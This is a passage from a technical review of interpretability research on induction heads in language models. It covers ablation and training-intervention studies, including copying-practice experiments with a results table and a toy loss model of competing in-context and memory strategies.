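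This could mean that the ordinary model does use something like induction on these tasks, and that HAPAX made the model learn an alternative. Previous-token heads also have other functions, such as joining the pieces of a word, so the ordinary model may have concentrated those functions in two heads. In either case, HAPAX shows that the ability can develop without strong induction, but not that the ordinary model's induction heads are unused.

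Şahin and colleagues also tried to suppress induction heads directly, but failed. When they penalised the heads' attention pattern, the pattern weakened but the model still learned to copy, by attending one position away from the usual one. Checking only the penalised pattern would have led to the wrong conclusion that copying was gone. When they reset any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, a model of 160 million parameters ended up with three times as many induction heads as normal. While copying still reduces the loss, blocking one way of copying mostly leads the model to learn another.

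### Having induction heads and depending on them

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, made the opposite change by adding copying practice to the training data. Each practice snippet consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. One training mix repeated them in the same order (forward), another reversed them (backward), and a third chose between the two orders at random. At first, a snippet preceded half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for all models of the same size.

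They then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. No layer had more than 24 heads, so this always meant one head per layer, or 4% to 8% of the model's heads. As a control, they removed one random head per layer. They tested the models with ten demonstrations on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list. Changes are relative to each model's accuracy with all heads intact.

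| Model size | Copying practice | Intact accuracy | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None | 9.6% | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5B | Forward | 7.8% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 0.5B | Backward | 8.4% | −8.3% | −1.2% |
| 0.5B | Mixed | 10.4% | −12.5% | 0.0% |
| 1B | None | 20.0% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1B | Forward | 15.2% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| 1B | Backward | 14.7% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
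| 1B | Mixed | 14.9% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

At every size, the model without copying practice lost the largest share of its accuracy when its induction heads were removed. Yet in the two smaller sizes, practice had produced slightly more induction heads and made them appear in earlier layers. Sabry and Belz conclude that having induction heads does not mean a model depends on them. They suggest that practice creates spare induction heads that can replace one another. This is plausible, but testing it would require removing the spares as well.

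The distinction is sound, but the evidence that practice reduces dependence is weaker than it looks. At 0.5 billion parameters, subtracting the effect of removing random heads reverses the order, and the loss becomes 10.4% without practice, 14.1% with forward practice and 12.5% with mixed practice. At 0.13 billion, the intact model without practice scored only 5.3%, and removing random heads raised that score by 17%, so these results are very noisy.

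At 1 billion, the model without practice had stronger induction heads and also depended on them more. Twelve of the heads removed from it had a positive induction score, compared with six in the forward-practice model.

The evidence is stronger that more copying practice didn't improve few-shot learning. The practice made little difference on standard benchmarks and lowered accuracy on the simple tasks at 1 billion parameters. Even on picking the first of three items, the model with forward practice scored 52.4%, against 69.4% for the model without practice. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that some of this may be because the snippets replaced natural text. At every size, the models with practice were also worse at predicting ordinary text.

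### Strategies that compete and share heads

In both studies, a change meant for one mechanism may have affected others, because mechanisms can share components while they develop. The handwriting models of Singh and colleagues are small enough for researchers to see how this happens. Each prompt contained two labeled images and a query image from the same class as one of them. Each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training.

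The model could therefore answer in two ways. It could find the matching example and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or it could remember which label belongs to the query's class and pick that label out of the prompt. The memory strategy needs the right label to be somewhere in the prompt, but the label doesn't have to be beside the matching image. Swapping the two labels in the prompt makes the strategies give opposite answers, which shows which one dominates. In-context learning dominated early in training, and the memory strategy later replaced it.

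The two strategies share the second layer, whose heads attend to a label and copy it to the output. They compete in the first layer, where heads copy each image's information to the label after it for in-context learning, while for the memory strategy each label mostly attends to itself. To check that the second layer is shared, the team took checkpoints from throughout training and replaced their second layer and output weights with those of the finished model. Checkpoints from after the initial flat stretch behaved almost exactly as they had before the swap, even those from stages when in-context learning was dominant.

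Cutting a shared component can't rank the strategies that use it. If $A$ is the part specific to in-context learning, $M$ the part specific to memory and $S$ the shared part, the support for the answer is roughly

$$AS + MS = (A+M)\,S .$$

Setting $S$ to zero removes everything, whether $A$ is nine times as large as $M$ or the reverse. To rank $A$ and $M$, an experimenter has to cut them separately or use prompts on which the strategies disagree.

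The strategies also affect each other's development. When the team reassigned the labels in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, the model made very slow progress. The model learned quickly when the team gave it the finished model's second layer and froze that layer. In-context learning thus emerged faster when a rival strategy was also useful. But if the memory strategy had already fully formed, in-context learning never emerged, even on data that allowed it. Blocking first-layer attention to the previous token throughout training prevented in-context learning but had little effect on how the memory strategy developed.

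Singh and colleagues reproduce this pattern with a simple loss function, in which gradient descent learns four vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

The starred vectors are the targets, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another. In-context learning needs $a$, memory needs $d$, and both need $b$ and $c$. Learning either strategy reduces the product, while the $\alpha$ term penalises keeping both $a$ and $d$. Memory takes longer to learn because $d$ is the longer vector, but a positive $\mu$ makes it the better strategy in the end. In simulations, in-context learning appears first and then fades.

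With $\mu=0$, in-context learning persists. This suggested making in-context matching easier by using exactly the same image for the query and its matching example. With this change, in-context learning persisted in the small model and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model.

These results also make training tests harder to interpret. If blocking one strategy during training prevents another from developing, the second might depend on the first in the finished model, or it might only have needed the first during training to build a part that both use. The result is easier to interpret when the second strategy still develops, as few-shot learning did under HAPAX, because this shows that the ability doesn't require what the experimenter suppressed.
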